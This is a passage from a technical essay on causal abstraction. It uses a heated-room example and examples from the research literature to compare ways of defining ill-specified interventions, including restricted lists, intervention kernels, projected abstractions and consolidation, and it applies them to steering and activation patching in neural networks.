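Foul air is as good a default as clean air if we only want consistency. When every allowed intervention fouls the air, the occupants are always unwell, and a human-level model with the equation W = unwell predicts this correctly. The burner is then the only allowed way to make the room warm, so the instruction to warm the room has a single, definite result, which is that everyone becomes unwell.

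Keeping the null intervention on the list would exclude the burner, because its probability of 0 is below the lower bound of 0.45. It would also exclude the heat pump with ventilation, because its probability of 1 is above the upper bound. The null intervention therefore rules out side effects on health, good or bad. Suppose the flue leaks so badly that the air is foul 90 per cent of the time. The occupants are then well with probability 0.1 under the plain heat pump, and still with probability 1 under the heat pump with ventilation. The bounds are now 0.05 and 0.55, so only the plain heat pump can be on the same list as the null intervention.

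In a house that is never warm without heating, the null intervention doesn't even exclude the burner. The untouched house gives no information about warm rooms, so the bounds are 0 and 1. A list with the null intervention and the burner then allows an exact transformation. (It does not allow a uniform one, which would also have to work for houses that are sometimes warm on their own.)

The choice of restriction must therefore depend on something other than consistency, such as which appliances the house has or what the person wants besides warmth.

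### What a short list leaves untested

With only the null intervention on each list, even Beckers and Halpern's two unrelated models passed as exact transformations of each other. An absurd model of the heated room can pass in the same way. Suppose that the occupants' health controls the temperature:

- W is well with probability 0.45.
- If W = well, then T = warm. Otherwise T is warm with probability 1/11.

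This model matches the probabilities for the untouched room exactly. For instance, it assigns probability 0.55 × 1/11 = 0.05 to the room being warm and the occupants unwell. If only the null intervention is allowed, the model is an exact transformation of the AI-level model. If the heat pump is also allowed, the model gives a wrong prediction. It predicts that the occupants will be well with probability 0.45 after the room is warmed, but the correct probability is 0.9.

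A longer list of allowed interventions can have the same defect. Beckers and Halpern's other pair of models, in which X₁ affects X₂ only in the first, passed partly because the second allowed only interventions that set both variables to the same value. Beckers and Halpern concede that the two models work the same way under these interventions. Setting X₁ alone in the second model would not change X₂, but the list excludes that experiment. It also excludes the null intervention, which would reveal the difference because, without intervention, the two variables always agree in the first model but not always in the second.

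A model that is correct for every intervention on its list can still fail for an action that isn't on it. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example with two quantities, A and B, in which each extra unit of A adds half a unit to B on average. Researchers run one experiment that raises the average of A by 1, which raises the average of B by 0.5, and another that changes only B. From these they correctly learn that A affects B. A third action also raises the average of A by 1, but it changes B directly as well, so the average of B rises by 1. Someone who looks only at A can't distinguish this action from the first experiment and will predict the wrong value of B. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that trusting such a model requires assumptions about all the actions people might take, including those the researchers never observed.

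The restriction therefore has to govern what people do as well as which cases they test.

### Stating the restriction without the omitted variable

Someone whose map has no variable for the air will find it hard to state a rule against setting the air, and can't check whether using an appliance would break it. Anyone who can do both could probably add the air to the map instead.

One reply is to restrict the type of action. The instruction "use only a heat pump" doesn't mention air, and a doctor can similarly prescribe from a fixed list of diets without measuring LDL or HDL. In the linear cholesterol example, the risk of heart disease is 14 per cent if the list contains only the diet that raises LDL, and 10 per cent if it contains only the diet that raises HDL. Either list makes the effect definite, even if the patient doesn't know why the other diet is missing.

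Whoever draws up the list still needs to know about the omitted variable, or at least to have tested each type of action. A type can also be too broad. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that surgeons can perform the same cataract operation at different times of day, in different places and with slightly different equipment. In an established science, experimental protocols and shared conventions limit this variation, often without anyone stating the limits in full.

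Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that such conventions exist for the variables that machine learning methods extract from data. They also describe a newer arrangement in which a language model proposes an experiment, a human scientist carries it out, and the model assesses the result. They recommend writing down which actions count as which interventions, because there is less reason to assume that the model and the scientist interpret changing only one variable in the same way.

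Even with a written list of AI-level interventions, someone has to know which appliance carries out which intervention to allow do(X_T = warm) and forbid do(X_T = warm, X_C = foul). If we needed a more detailed model to match appliances to interventions, we would need another to interpret that one, and so on. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that causal abstraction rests on this infinite regress unless someone specifies directly how actions correspond to interventions. They make an exception for artificial neural networks, where an experimenter can set a neuron's activation and it seems clear which intervention this is.

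### Selecting actions by their results

It is tempting to delete every action that doesn't have the effect the human-level model predicts. But then, as Jørgensen and colleagues proved, every model that fits the undisturbed data passes every test. Their proof turns the usual mathematical definition of an intervention into a rule for classifying actions. Under this rule, an action counts as do(T = warm) if

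- it makes T warm,
- every other variable still depends on its direct causes as the model describes, and
- the action creates no dependences that the model's causal graph excludes.

An action meets these conditions exactly when its result is the one the model predicts for do(T = warm), so no action that meets them can refute the model.

The rule does not exclude even the absurd model in which health controls the temperature. That model predicts that warming the room leaves the occupants well with probability 0.45. None of the three appliances produces this result, so under the rule each must have interfered with the occupants' health as well as warming the room.

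Jørgensen and colleagues also apply the rule to total cholesterol. In their simplified example, LDL and HDL vary independently around an average of 0, and a score for heart disease is 2 × LDL − HDL plus noise. In undisturbed data, the score is on average half a unit higher for each extra unit of total cholesterol. A model in which the total causes heart disease therefore predicts that raising the average total by 1 will raise the average score by 0.5. If someone does this by raising LDL alone, the score rises by 2. Under the circular rule, this result doesn't contradict the model, because the action doesn't count as an intervention on total cholesterol alone. An action that raises LDL and HDL by half a unit each does count, since the score then rises by 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.

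Implementations can be sorted by result without circularity, because the results come from the AI-level model and a person can have an independent reason to keep one group, such as wanting healthy occupants. The sorting becomes circular if the person keeps whichever group agrees with the human-level model and then cites the agreement as evidence for that model.

To see whether a better rule exists, Jørgensen and colleagues list four properties that a reasonable rule might have:

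- *Matching:* if an action has the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- *No conflict:* if an action counts as two interventions, the model predicts the same result for both.
- *Independence from the list:* whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- *No new dependences:* an action that creates dependences excluded by the model's graph doesn't count as any intervention.

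They prove that a rule with all four properties must agree with the circular rule about every action that changes the distribution of the variables in the model. Suppose such an action counts as an intervention d. Since the action creates no new dependences, some intervention b in the model would produce the same result, although b may have to change many variables at once. When b is considered alongside d, the action counts as b because of matching and still counts as d because of independence from the list. Since there can be no conflict, the model must predict the same result for d as for b, and this is the action's result.

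A rule that allows results to refute a model must give up at least one of these properties. Jørgensen and colleagues examine several such rules. One gives up the "no conflict" property by counting an action as an intervention on a variable if it sets that variable as intended, even if it also changes others. For example, the burner counts as both do(T = warm) and do(W = unwell). Experiments can now refute a model, but if both the heat pump and the burner are available, the experiments refute every model of T and W. This brings back the original problem, and the only solution is again to shorten the list of allowed actions.

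Another rule gives up matching and allows only interventions that cut a variable off completely from its causes. Raising LDL then counts as an intervention on total cholesterol, and the unexpected rise in heart disease refutes the model. But the rule also requires that any variable the action doesn't set still vary with its causes. In the heated room, nothing can vary with T once an appliance has made it constant. All three appliances, including the plain heat pump, therefore count as having set the occupants' health too.

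Jørgensen and colleagues also consider allowing only the simplest actions that set a variable to the intended value. They imagine paying people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week to learn how this affects the heart. If the participants also started exercising vigorously to offset the harm, the study would no longer measure the effect of smoking. Smoking and exercising is not the simplest way to take up smoking, so the rule excludes it. This seems right, but the rule requires a measure of simplicity that doesn't come from the model under test.

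Different measures of simplicity can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a coarse model is correct. In another example from the paper, a person can go to one of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the positions on the left give a reward and one gives a penalty. A coarse model that records only the side predicts a reward with probability 2/3 for going left. This is correct if the simplest action is the least specific one, which is to choose a position on the left at random. It is wrong if the simplest action is the one that takes the fewest steps, because the person then always goes to the nearest position on the left, which gives the penalty.

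The appliances raise the same difficulty. If we measure simplicity by how many AI-level variables an appliance sets, the heat pump is simpler, because it sets one and the burner sets two. If we count moving parts instead, the burner is simpler.

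## Averaging over implementations or putting the missing information back

Instead of restricting the list of interventions, one can keep all three appliances and accept that the human-level model will sometimes be wrong, or add back to the model some of the information that the map discarded.

### How wrong a single prediction must be

Beckers and colleagues use a worst-case error, which is at least 1 in the heated room. If the background conditions have probabilities, however, they average the error over those conditions before looking for the worst intervention, so a model can hedge. If it predicts that the occupants will be well with probability 0.5 after do(T = warm), it is off by 0.4 for the plain heat pump and by 0.5 for the other two appliances, and no other prediction has a smaller worst-case error. But a forecast of 0.5 does little to help someone decide whether to turn on the heating.

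The worst case may also be rare. Beckers and colleagues therefore define an *expected error*, which uses a probability distribution over the implementations of each human-level intervention. They think people often know enough to supply this distribution. For example, someone may know that a heater has a fan, which probably spreads the warmth evenly through the room. Suppose that 60 per cent of people who warm a room use the heat pump, 30 per cent use the heat pump with ventilation and 10 per cent use the burner. The occupants are then well with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.84.

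| Predicted probability of being well | Error for the heat pump | Error with ventilation | Error for the burner | Worst-case error | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.168 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.12 |

The prediction with the smallest expected error is 0.9, which is exactly right for the most common appliance. The average outcome, 0.84, has a larger expected error. The measure compares the prediction with each appliance separately, so when we predict 0.84, guessing slightly too low for two appliances doesn't make up for guessing far too high for the third.

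These figures count a wrong prediction about health as an error of 1, but Beckers and colleagues let the modeller decide how much each human-level variable matters. If a modeller cares only about the thermometer and gives health a weight of zero, none of the appliances causes any error. The modeller can't give foul air a weight, because the measure compares human-level states and the air isn't part of them, so the burner causes error only because it makes people unwell.

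Beckers and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps to interpret the error. If each human-level variable summarises its own group of AI-level variables, one can always change the AI-level equations so that the human-level model becomes an exact abstraction. In their construction, the variables that the map leaves out no longer affect anything. Using a map without the air therefore amounts to assuming that air has no effect on health, and leaving it out would be harmless if that were true.

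### Intervention kernels

In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Eigil Rischel and Sebastian Weichwald average the outcomes before comparing them with the prediction. They require the modeller to supply an *intervention kernel*, a probability distribution over the implementations of each human-level intervention. They test the human-level model by drawing an implementation from the kernel, computing its result in the detailed model and mapping that result back to the human level. With the weights above, a prediction of 0.84 for do(T = warm) has zero error.

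The average probability of 0.84 is the right answer for a health official who wants to know how many people will be well in a town where households use the appliances in these proportions. It doesn't apply to any single house, because no appliance leaves the occupants well with that probability.

Their definition assigns every detailed variable to a coarse one, so the air must be grouped with the temperature under T. The kernel for do(T = warm) then sets the room to warm and the air to clean with probability 0.84 or foul with probability 0.16. The plain heat pump, which does not change the air, contributes 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to the probability of clean air and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 to the probability of foul air.

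Rischel and Weichwald prefer a kernel to a list of allowed interventions because a kernel can give more weight to the more likely ones. For example, one could raise the temperature of a gas by giving a single molecule an extremely high speed. Rubenstein and colleagues' approach would let us exclude that intervention, but a list doesn't show that some of the remaining ways to raise the temperature are much more likely than others. A kernel can also exclude interventions. If doctors prescribe only diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, the kernel gives the other diets no weight, and replacing LDL and HDL with total cholesterol causes less error.

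This is a good objection if the model has to describe what people already do. However, a list can also serve as a rule that people follow, such as a ban on burners, which changes what happens in the house. A kernel cannot serve as a rule, because giving burners a weight of 0.1 only predicts what happens.

A kernel also doesn't remove the conflict with the null intervention. In the untouched house, the occupants are well in 90 per cent of warm spells, but after do(T = warm) the figure should be 84 per cent. Rischel and Weichwald's models have no hidden common causes, so a model in which warmth affects health must use the same figure for both. A model with dependent background variables can match both, since 0.84 lies between the bounds of 0.45 and 0.95 derived earlier, but only if warming a room that would otherwise have been cold leaves people well 78 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5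 × 0.78 = 0.84). This difference between the two kinds of room is spurious, because in the AI-level model the burner harms people just as much if the room was going to be warm anyway.

### Errors that add up

Rischel and Weichwald show that simplifying a model in several steps can produce a large overall error even when the error at each step is small. In their example, two air conditioners, each with 100 settings, influence a room's temperature, which has 100 levels. One simplification removes the influence of the second air conditioner, and the next removes that of the first. Rischel and Weichwald compare the models' predictions when both air conditioners are at setting 100.

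They first use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The two steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but together they have an error of 1.52. The original model gives a temperature above the lowest level in 39 per cent of cases, and the final model in about 1 per cent. (The paper prints 0.01 per cent, but its equations give 1.2.)

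Rischel and Weichwald therefore use the *Jensen–Shannon distance*. Suppose someone flips a coin to decide which of two models to draw an observation from, then shows the observation to a second person. The distance between the models is 0 if the second person can learn nothing about the coin flip from the observation, and 1 if they can always work out the result. For the air conditioners, the errors of the two steps are now 0.2 and 0.22, and the total error is 0.37. Rischel and Weichwald prove that the total error can never exceed the sum of the errors of the steps.

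Beckers and colleagues' measure has no such simple rule. If someone approximates the detailed model and then abstracts it, a small error can grow, because two detailed states that are close may map to coarse states that are far apart.

Rischel and Weichwald object to having to choose weights for that measure. A modeller has little basis for deciding which variables matter without knowing what the model is for, and a modeller who does know can instead judge the model by the actions it recommends. Their own distance needs no weights, but it cannot give an error about someone's health more weight than an error about the thermometer.

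### Treating the lost information as chance

Xia and Bareinboim start from the abstract invariance condition, which lets a map merge two detailed states only if they have the same effects. They point out that people who use abstractions usually assume this condition but can seldom check it, because they don't know the true equations. The condition fails whenever a compressed description discards something that matters later. They look for a coarse model that is well-defined even when it fails.

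Their insurance example has two companies as well as the three plans described earlier. The companies offer the plans in different proportions:

| | Good cheap plan (approval 0.9) | Bad cheap plan (approval 0.1) | Expensive plan (approval 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Company 2 | 10% | 40% | 50% |

The analyst records the company, whether the plan is cheap or expensive, and whether the company approves the claim. Xia and Bareinboim split the plan into its price, which the analyst sees, and the identity of the cheap plan, which the analyst doesn't see. The unseen part becomes a new background variable. The coarse equation for approval reconstructs the original plan from both parts and gives the same result as the detailed equation. Xia and Bareinboim call this kind of model a *projected abstraction*.

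The new variable gets its probability distribution from the proportions in which each company offers the two cheap plans. Four out of five cheap plans from company 1 are good, so choosing a cheap plan there leads to approval with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At company 2 the probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

In the main version of the example, the two companies are equally common, so the overall probability is 0.50, but the paper prints 0.596. That figure is 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.26, which uses the weights from a version in the appendix where 70 per cent of plans come from company 1. The paper prints 0.5 for that version, so the two figures seem to be swapped.

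Xia and Bareinboim give an algorithm that builds a projected abstraction from any detailed model of the kind they consider. They prove that the abstraction agrees with the detailed model on every observational, interventional and counterfactual question that can be stated in the coarse model. The proof assumes that "choose a cheap plan" means drawing one at random with the probabilities above. Good and bad plans still have different effects, so the agreement is with an average over plans, weighted by the probabilities the method specifies.

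### Choosing the average

The appendix considers other ways to define the effect of a cheap plan. One is to declare that "cheap" means the good plan. Another is to count only the customers whose claims would succeed under both cheap plans, and a third is to count all those whose claims would succeed under at least one. If the results under the two plans are independent, the last two definitions give 0.09 and 0.91. Xia and Bareinboim reject such extremes because an analyst who asks about cheap plans is unlikely to mean any of them.

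Giving each customer the cheap plan they would have had anyway is more attractive, but the rule doesn't apply to the half who would have had the expensive plan. It also makes the model depend on whatever led each person to their plan, which is usually unobserved and can make the effect harder to estimate.

Xia and Bareinboim therefore use the usual proportions, but they also take the causes of the merged variable into account. If the proportions ignored the company, choosing a cheap plan would have the same effect at both companies, although company 1 offers far more good plans. This isn't enough if the data don't include the company. They might instead record each customer's hospital, which doesn't influence the plan but gives information about the company, because people choose hospitals that their insurer covers. Xia and Bareinboim's general formula therefore also includes the part of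 the background that the plan shares with other variables.

For the heated room, the method gives a different answer from the intervention kernel. If the group for T again includes both the air and the temperature, the method uses the proportions of clean and foul air in rooms that are warm without intervention. The air is clean in 90 per cent of those rooms, so do(T = warm) leaves the occupants well with probability 0.9. Because the proportions come from undisturbed rooms, the calculation doesn't require knowing which appliances exist, but the answer would also stay the same if every household bought a burner.

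### Extra arrows in the causal graph

Treating the lost information as chance also changes which variables directly affect each other. In the detailed insurance model, the company affects approval only through the plan, so once we set the plan, the company makes no difference. In the coarse model, when we set the plan to "cheap", the probability of approval is still 0.74 for one company and 0.26 for the other. The coarse graph therefore needs an arrow directly from company to approval.

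Xia and Bareinboim give three rules for adding these arrows. In each, X is a variable that merges states with different effects, and Y is one of the variables it affects:

- If Z causes X, add an arrow from Z to Y.
- If Z and X have a hidden common cause, add a hidden common cause of Z and Y and another of X and Y.
- If X also causes Z, add a hidden common cause of Z and Y.

The last rule covers cases like that of the canary and the occupants, who breathe the same air.

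Xia and Bareinboim prove that applying these rules repeatedly adds exactly the arrows the coarse model needs. An analyst can then use standard methods to determine which causal effects can be computed from the data. In the insurance example, the analyst can compare cheap plans within each company and average over the companies, without knowing which cheap plan each person had.

To use the method, the analyst needs to know the coarse causal graph and which variables merge states with different effects, but doesn't need the detailed equations. But the extra arrows can prevent the analyst from estimating an effect. For example, the second rule adds a hidden common cause of X and Y, which can make it impossible to separate the effect of X on Y from correlation. Xia and Bareinboim accept that in such cases it may be better to choose a map that doesn't merge the states.

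### Experiments with coloured digits

Xia and Bareinboim test both parts of the method on images of handwritten digits. In the first experiment, the computer picks a digit from 0 to 9 at random. Odd digits are red with probability 0.9 and even digits are blue with probability 0.9. Blue images are light with probability 0.7, and red ones with probability 0.3. A label then gives the colour, but is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The coarse model keeps the digit, the label and whether the image is light or dark, and discards everything else about the image, including its colour.

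The task is to estimate how often the label is "red" when someone makes the image light and the digit is 0. Under the projected definition, the stated probabilities give about 0.14 for this case and about 0.74 for an odd digit. A model without an arrow from digit to label has to give the same answer for every digit, and the rate of "red" labels among all light images is 0.34.

They trained three neural networks ten times each, one on the full images, one on the coarse variables with the original graph, and one on the coarse variables with the extra arrow. With more data, the errors of the first and third fell, and the third had the lower error. The second never learned the right answer, and the probabilities above explain why more data could not help. The paper plots these errors but doesn't list their values.

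The second experiment asks whether a network can generate realistic images from a very small description. Each digit has its own colour with probability 0.9: zeros are usually red, for instance, and fives cyan. The network has to produce three sets of images:

- images in which the digit happens to be 0, which are mostly red zeros
- images after someone sets the digit to 0, which are zeros of all colours
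- images that originally showed a 5, as they would have looked with a 0 instead, which are mostly cyan zeros

An earlier method by Xia and Bareinboim did this fairly well when it described each image with 16 numbers, but failed when it had only one binary digit. The new method produced good images in all three cases with a single binary digit. In another test, with descriptions of 1 to 256 binary digits, the old method's images improved gradually as the descriptions got longer, while the new method's were good at every length. Xia and Bareinboim show sample images for these comparisons but give no numerical scores.

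The new method succeeds because it samples the missing details instead of trying to recover them. If an image needs 100 bits and the description has 10, the method draws the other 90 at random from values that usually go with those 10. The result is a typical image that may differ from the one described. That is fine for generating pictures, but a plausible guess is little help to someone who wants to know whether the air in a particular room is foul.

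### Splitting a concept by its effects

Another option is to restore the distinction, most obviously by adding the air to the map, so that each appliance has its own human-level intervention. But someone has to realise that air matters and be able to find it in the AI-level model. The map then needs a variable for the air even when the person is asking only about warmth.

Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona developed *causal feature learning*, a method for finding the necessary distinctions from data. As Xia and Bareinboim explain, this method, used in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, compares two groupings of detailed states. The first puts two states together if the outcome is equally likely after observing either of them, and the second does so if it is equally likely after setting either of them. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, apart from exceptional cases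 with probability zero, states grouped together in the first are also grouped together in the second. Observational data can therefore show which states are safe to merge, and experiments can show whether more can be merged.

Beckers and colleagues applied the method to winds and sea surface temperatures at many places in the equatorial Pacific. They report that one of the temperature groups it found corresponds to what people normally call El Niño. The groups were meant to give the coarse wind variable a definite effect on temperature no matter how someone changed the winds, but in practice this held only approximately.

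Groups based on effects don't always match the concepts people started with. In the insurance example, the good cheap plan and the expensive plan both lead to approval with probability 0.9, so they form one group and the bad cheap plan forms the other. Choosing a plan from either group has a definite effect, but the groups no longer separate cheap plans from expensive ones. If we keep that distinction too, each of the original three plans ends up in its own group.

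We can similarly group the heated room's combinations of temperature and air by their effects on health. "Warm with clean air" makes the occupants well and the other three combinations make them unwell, so the resulting concept is closer to "comfortable" than to "warm". To keep the person's concept, we can instead split "warm" into "warm with clean air" and "warm with foul air", and leave "cold" as it is. These three values are enough to predict health. But if the map also includes the canary, which lives only if the air is clean, we have to split "cold" as well, and the variable then contains all the information about the air.

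Splitting "warm" works in the painted room, where adding the air to the map didn't. If "warm" ends at 25 degrees and anything higher counts as "hot", each has a definite effect. In the original room, a separate variable for the air is more convenient than splitting, because the plain heat pump sets the temperature without changing the air and so can't be used to select between "warm with clean air" and "warm with foul air".

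Finding the groups requires data that record the detailed states along with their outcomes.

### Keeping the interventions without the variable

*Do Not Marginalize Mechanisms, Rather Consolidate!*, by Moritz Willig and colleagues, removes a variable but keeps the interventions on it. In their row of dominoes, the simplified model contains only the dominoes we care about. Its equation for the last one also takes a list of what people have done to the others. The last domino falls if someone pushes the first, unless somebody holds one of the dominoes in between. (It also falls if someone pushes over a domino further along and nobody holds a later one.)

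They call this *consolidation*. Formally, a consolidated model is a function that takes the background variables and a set of interventions and returns the values of the chosen variables. These values must have the same distribution as in the original model for every allowed set of interventions. In the heated room, the equation for health becomes

- if someone has set the air to clean, W = well exactly when T = warm
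- if someone has set the air to foul, W = unwell
- if nobody has set the air, W = well exactly when T = warm and U_C = clean

The model has no variable for the air, so we can't use it to work out how often the air is foul. Yet it gives the correct probabilities for all three appliances, 0.9, 1 and 0, if we specify whether the appliance sets the air and, if so, to what. If we specify only "make the room warm", the model defaults to the case where the air is left alone and gives 0.9.

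Willig and colleagues also describe a milling machine whose cutting tool loses an average of 15 per cent of its sharpness a day. Workers can restore the tool to full sharpness by grinding it. The consolidated model calculates the tool's sharpness as 0.85 to the power of the number of days since the last grinding, without calculating it for every day in between. If workers grind the tool on days 12 and 24, its sharpness on day 30 is 0.85⁶, or about 38 per cent. A model that no longer included the grinding interventions would give 0.85³⁰, or less than 1 per cent.

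Consolidation can also show that an intervention doesn't matter. In another example, a computer-controlled player in a platform game can go for a coin, a power-up, an enemy or the finishing flag. The original model has dozens of variables, and the experimenters can ban the player from targeting the coin, the power-up or the enemy. Only the ban on the coin appears in the simplified equations, because the player never goes for the power-up or the enemy.

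This method is the most demanding of these repairs because it requires the full structural equations and the list of possible interventions. The equations may also fail to become simpler, since each intervention on a removed variable can add another case. As when the air is included in the map, whoever uses the model must know what each appliance does to the air.

### When an optimiser chooses the implementation

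An average over implementations, like the average over surgeons, is reliable only if implementations are chosen with the assumed probabilities. Rischel and Weichwald state this as a condition for applying their results to the real world. Carrying out a coarse intervention must have the same effect as drawing a detailed one from the kernel and carrying that out.

Suppose a controller has to keep the room warm as cheaply as possible, and the burner is the cheapest appliance. The controller will use it every time. Based on the average, we would expect healthy occupants in 84 of a hundred such houses, but none would have them. The weight of 0.1 accurately reflected how often people used burners, but the controller doesn't choose appliances the way those people did.

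The controller ranks the appliances by cost, and the cheapest happens to be the harmful one. If it ranked them by health, it would use the heat pump with ventilation, and 0.84 would be too pessimistic. The average would be unreliable even if cost had nothing to do with health. If each appliance were equally likely to be the cheapest, the probability of being well would be (0.9 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.63. Every house with the same prices would also get the same appliance, so good and bad results would not balance out across houses.

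Rare implementations are the most dangerous. If only one household in a thousand uses a certain heater, its effects can change the average by at most 0.001, and a modeller might reasonably ignore it. But if that heater is slightly cheaper than the others, an optimiser will install it everywhere. In the insurance example, a company that wants to sell cheap plans and pay as few claims as possible will offer only the bad one. Approval then falls to 0.1, whichever company it is.

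One could give all the weight to the implementation the optimiser will choose. The prediction would then be correct until a change in prices or in the optimiser's goal led to a different choice. Predicting the optimiser's choice also requires knowing which implementations are available and how the optimiser ranks them. Someone who knows that the optimiser will choose the burner, and what the burner does, can simply forbid the burner.

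The worst-case error doesn't depend on who chooses the appliance or why, as long as the choice is on the list. With all three appliances on the list, we know only that a forecast of 0.5 is off by at most 0.5, which would be true whatever the actual probability was. With the burner removed from the list, the model can predict 0.95 and be off by at most 0.05, even if an optimiser chooses between the two heat pumps.

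## Setting one concept in a neural network in several ways

Ill-defined interventions are easier to study in a neural network than in a house. A network turns its input into an output through many layers of simple calculations, and researchers can read or overwrite any of the intermediate numbers, called *activations*. As Jørgensen and colleagues noted, when researchers overwrite an activation, it seems clear which AI-level intervention they have made but less clear which human-level intervention it counts as. There are several ways to make a network behave as if the day were Friday or the user were a woman, and they don't always lead to the same behaviour.

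### Copying, steering and editing

An *interchange intervention* runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copies some of the activations from the source run into the base run. *Causal Abstraction* illustrates this with a network that receives two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Suppose neither pair matches in the base input, and the first pair in the source input is two triangles. Copying the activations thought to encode whether the first pair matches should make the network treat that pair as matching and change its output from "true" to "false".

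*Steering* adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations instead. If h is the list of activations at one layer, steering replaces it with

h′ = h + αv,

where v is a direction and α the strength. A common choice for v is the average activation on texts that have some property minus the average on texts that lack it. A third method is to edit the input text, for instance by replacing "he" with "she", and leave the network alone.

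*Causal Abstraction* tests only the copying of activations. In its procedure, a pattern of activations gets a human-level value only if some input produces that pattern, and the value is whatever the human-level model gives for that input. Other patterns get no human-level value. Editing the text counts as an intervention on the input, not on the concept.

Their test still covers many implementations. A pair of triangles, a pair of squares and a pair of pentagons each count as a match, so copying from any of these pairs should have the same effect. The usual score is the share of copying experiments in which the network's output agrees with the human-level model. Like any expected error, this score is an average, so it can stay high even if copying from a rare source has a different effect.

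Researchers can define the intervention map for steering, but Geiger and colleagues warn that they may then learn how to control the network without learning how it reasons. The copying test mostly does not cover steering. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues mathematically that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce.

### What a difference in behaviour can mean

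If two methods of setting a concept lead to different behaviour, there are three possible explanations. One method may also change another human concept, as the burner changes the air. The methods may differ inside the network in a way that nobody has a word for, as the two vibrating heat pumps do. Or one method may be faulty, either because it doesn't set the concept or because it puts the network in a state where the activations no longer mean what they usually do.

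| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Unmapped human concept | The methods give that concept different values, and the difference in behaviour disappears when experimenters hold it fixed |
| Internal difference without a human name | Both methods set the concept and keep the activations in their usual range, but holding other human concepts fixed doesn't remove the difference |
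| Faulty intervention | The concept fails an independent check, or the difference disappears when experimenters bring the activations back into their usual range |

More than one explanation can be true of the same experiment. Only an unmapped human concept makes the network resemble the heated room.

### Two routes to an average of 500

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave the language model Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one roughly match that distribution, so one can read off the mean and spread of its predictions.

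Researchers started with lists that had an average of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. To reach an average of 500, they steered the activations towards those for an average of 700. When they moved the activations in a straight line, the average reached 500 but the predictions spread much more widely. When they followed the curve formed by the activations for averages between 300 and 700, the spread stayed close to 100.

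Spread is a human concept, and a map that includes only the average leaves it out. Suppose the map also records how often the model predicts a number above 700. If the predictions are normally distributed with an average of 500, about 2 per cent of them are above 700 when the standard deviation is 100, and about 16 per cent when it is 200. "Set the average to 500" would then be ill-defined for the same reason as "make the room warm".

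However, the straight line also takes the activations off the curve, and the predictions no longer follow a normal distribution, so the intervention may be faulty as well. To find out how much the spread explains, one could restore it to 100 without changing the average and see whether any difference remains. A second steering vector may not be enough to restore the spread, because Sarfati and colleagues found that the activations for a given average and spread are not simply the sum of one shift for the average and another for the spread.

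A wide spread doesn't necessarily indicate a fault. When the average of the numbers in the list switched from 300 to 700, the model's average adjusted quickly, but its spread widened and took about 300 tokens (here, numbers and commas) to return to normal. Changing the average through the text can therefore also change the spread, at least temporarily.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and moved the activations from one answer to another in 50 steps. On the curved path, the model's probability passed through the days in between. On the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely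 than any single day.

They also measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model gives without intervention:

| Concept | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

This result supports only the explanation that the intervention is faulty. Both paths end at the same activations, so they set the day to Friday in the same way. They differ in between, where a point on the straight line may not represent any day. Wurgaft and colleagues did not identify a second human concept that changed.

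### Activations that the network never produces

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines three common methods of intervening on networks and finds that all of them move activations away from their natural distribution. It uses a small invented network to explain why this can matter even if the intervention seems to work.

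The network sorts inputs into class A and class B, each of which contains two kinds of input. Class A inputs activate either unit 1 or unit 2, and class B inputs activate neither. Adding the average difference between the classes to one kind of class B input makes the network output "A", as intended. But this happens because the change activates unit 3, which is inactive for all real inputs in both classes.

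Grant and colleagues then add a third class, C, and a signal from elsewhere in the network. When the signal is 0.9, their equations give these scores, and the highest score determines the answer (A wins a tie with B):

| How the experimenter sets the class to A | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from one kind of A input | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.1 | A |
| Copying from the other kind | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.1 | A |
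| Adding the average difference | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 | C |

Setting the same concept to the same value therefore produces different outputs. Unit 3 has no human meaning in this example, and the activations lie outside their usual range, so the intervention is faulty. Moving the activations back to the nearest point between the two kinds of A input turns unit 3 off. The network then no longer outputs "A", even in the original two-class version, because the point halfway between two real A inputs doesn't activate unit 1 or unit 2 either.

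In an experiment with small trained networks, Grant and colleagues compared two ways of finding the activations that carry a concept. The first used only the network's answers, and the second instead used a target built from natural activations. Interventions based on either method gave the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time, but their distance from the natural distribution was 0.032 with the first method and 0.007 with the second. Larger distances were associated with worse results on classes that the experimenters had left out when finding the activations.

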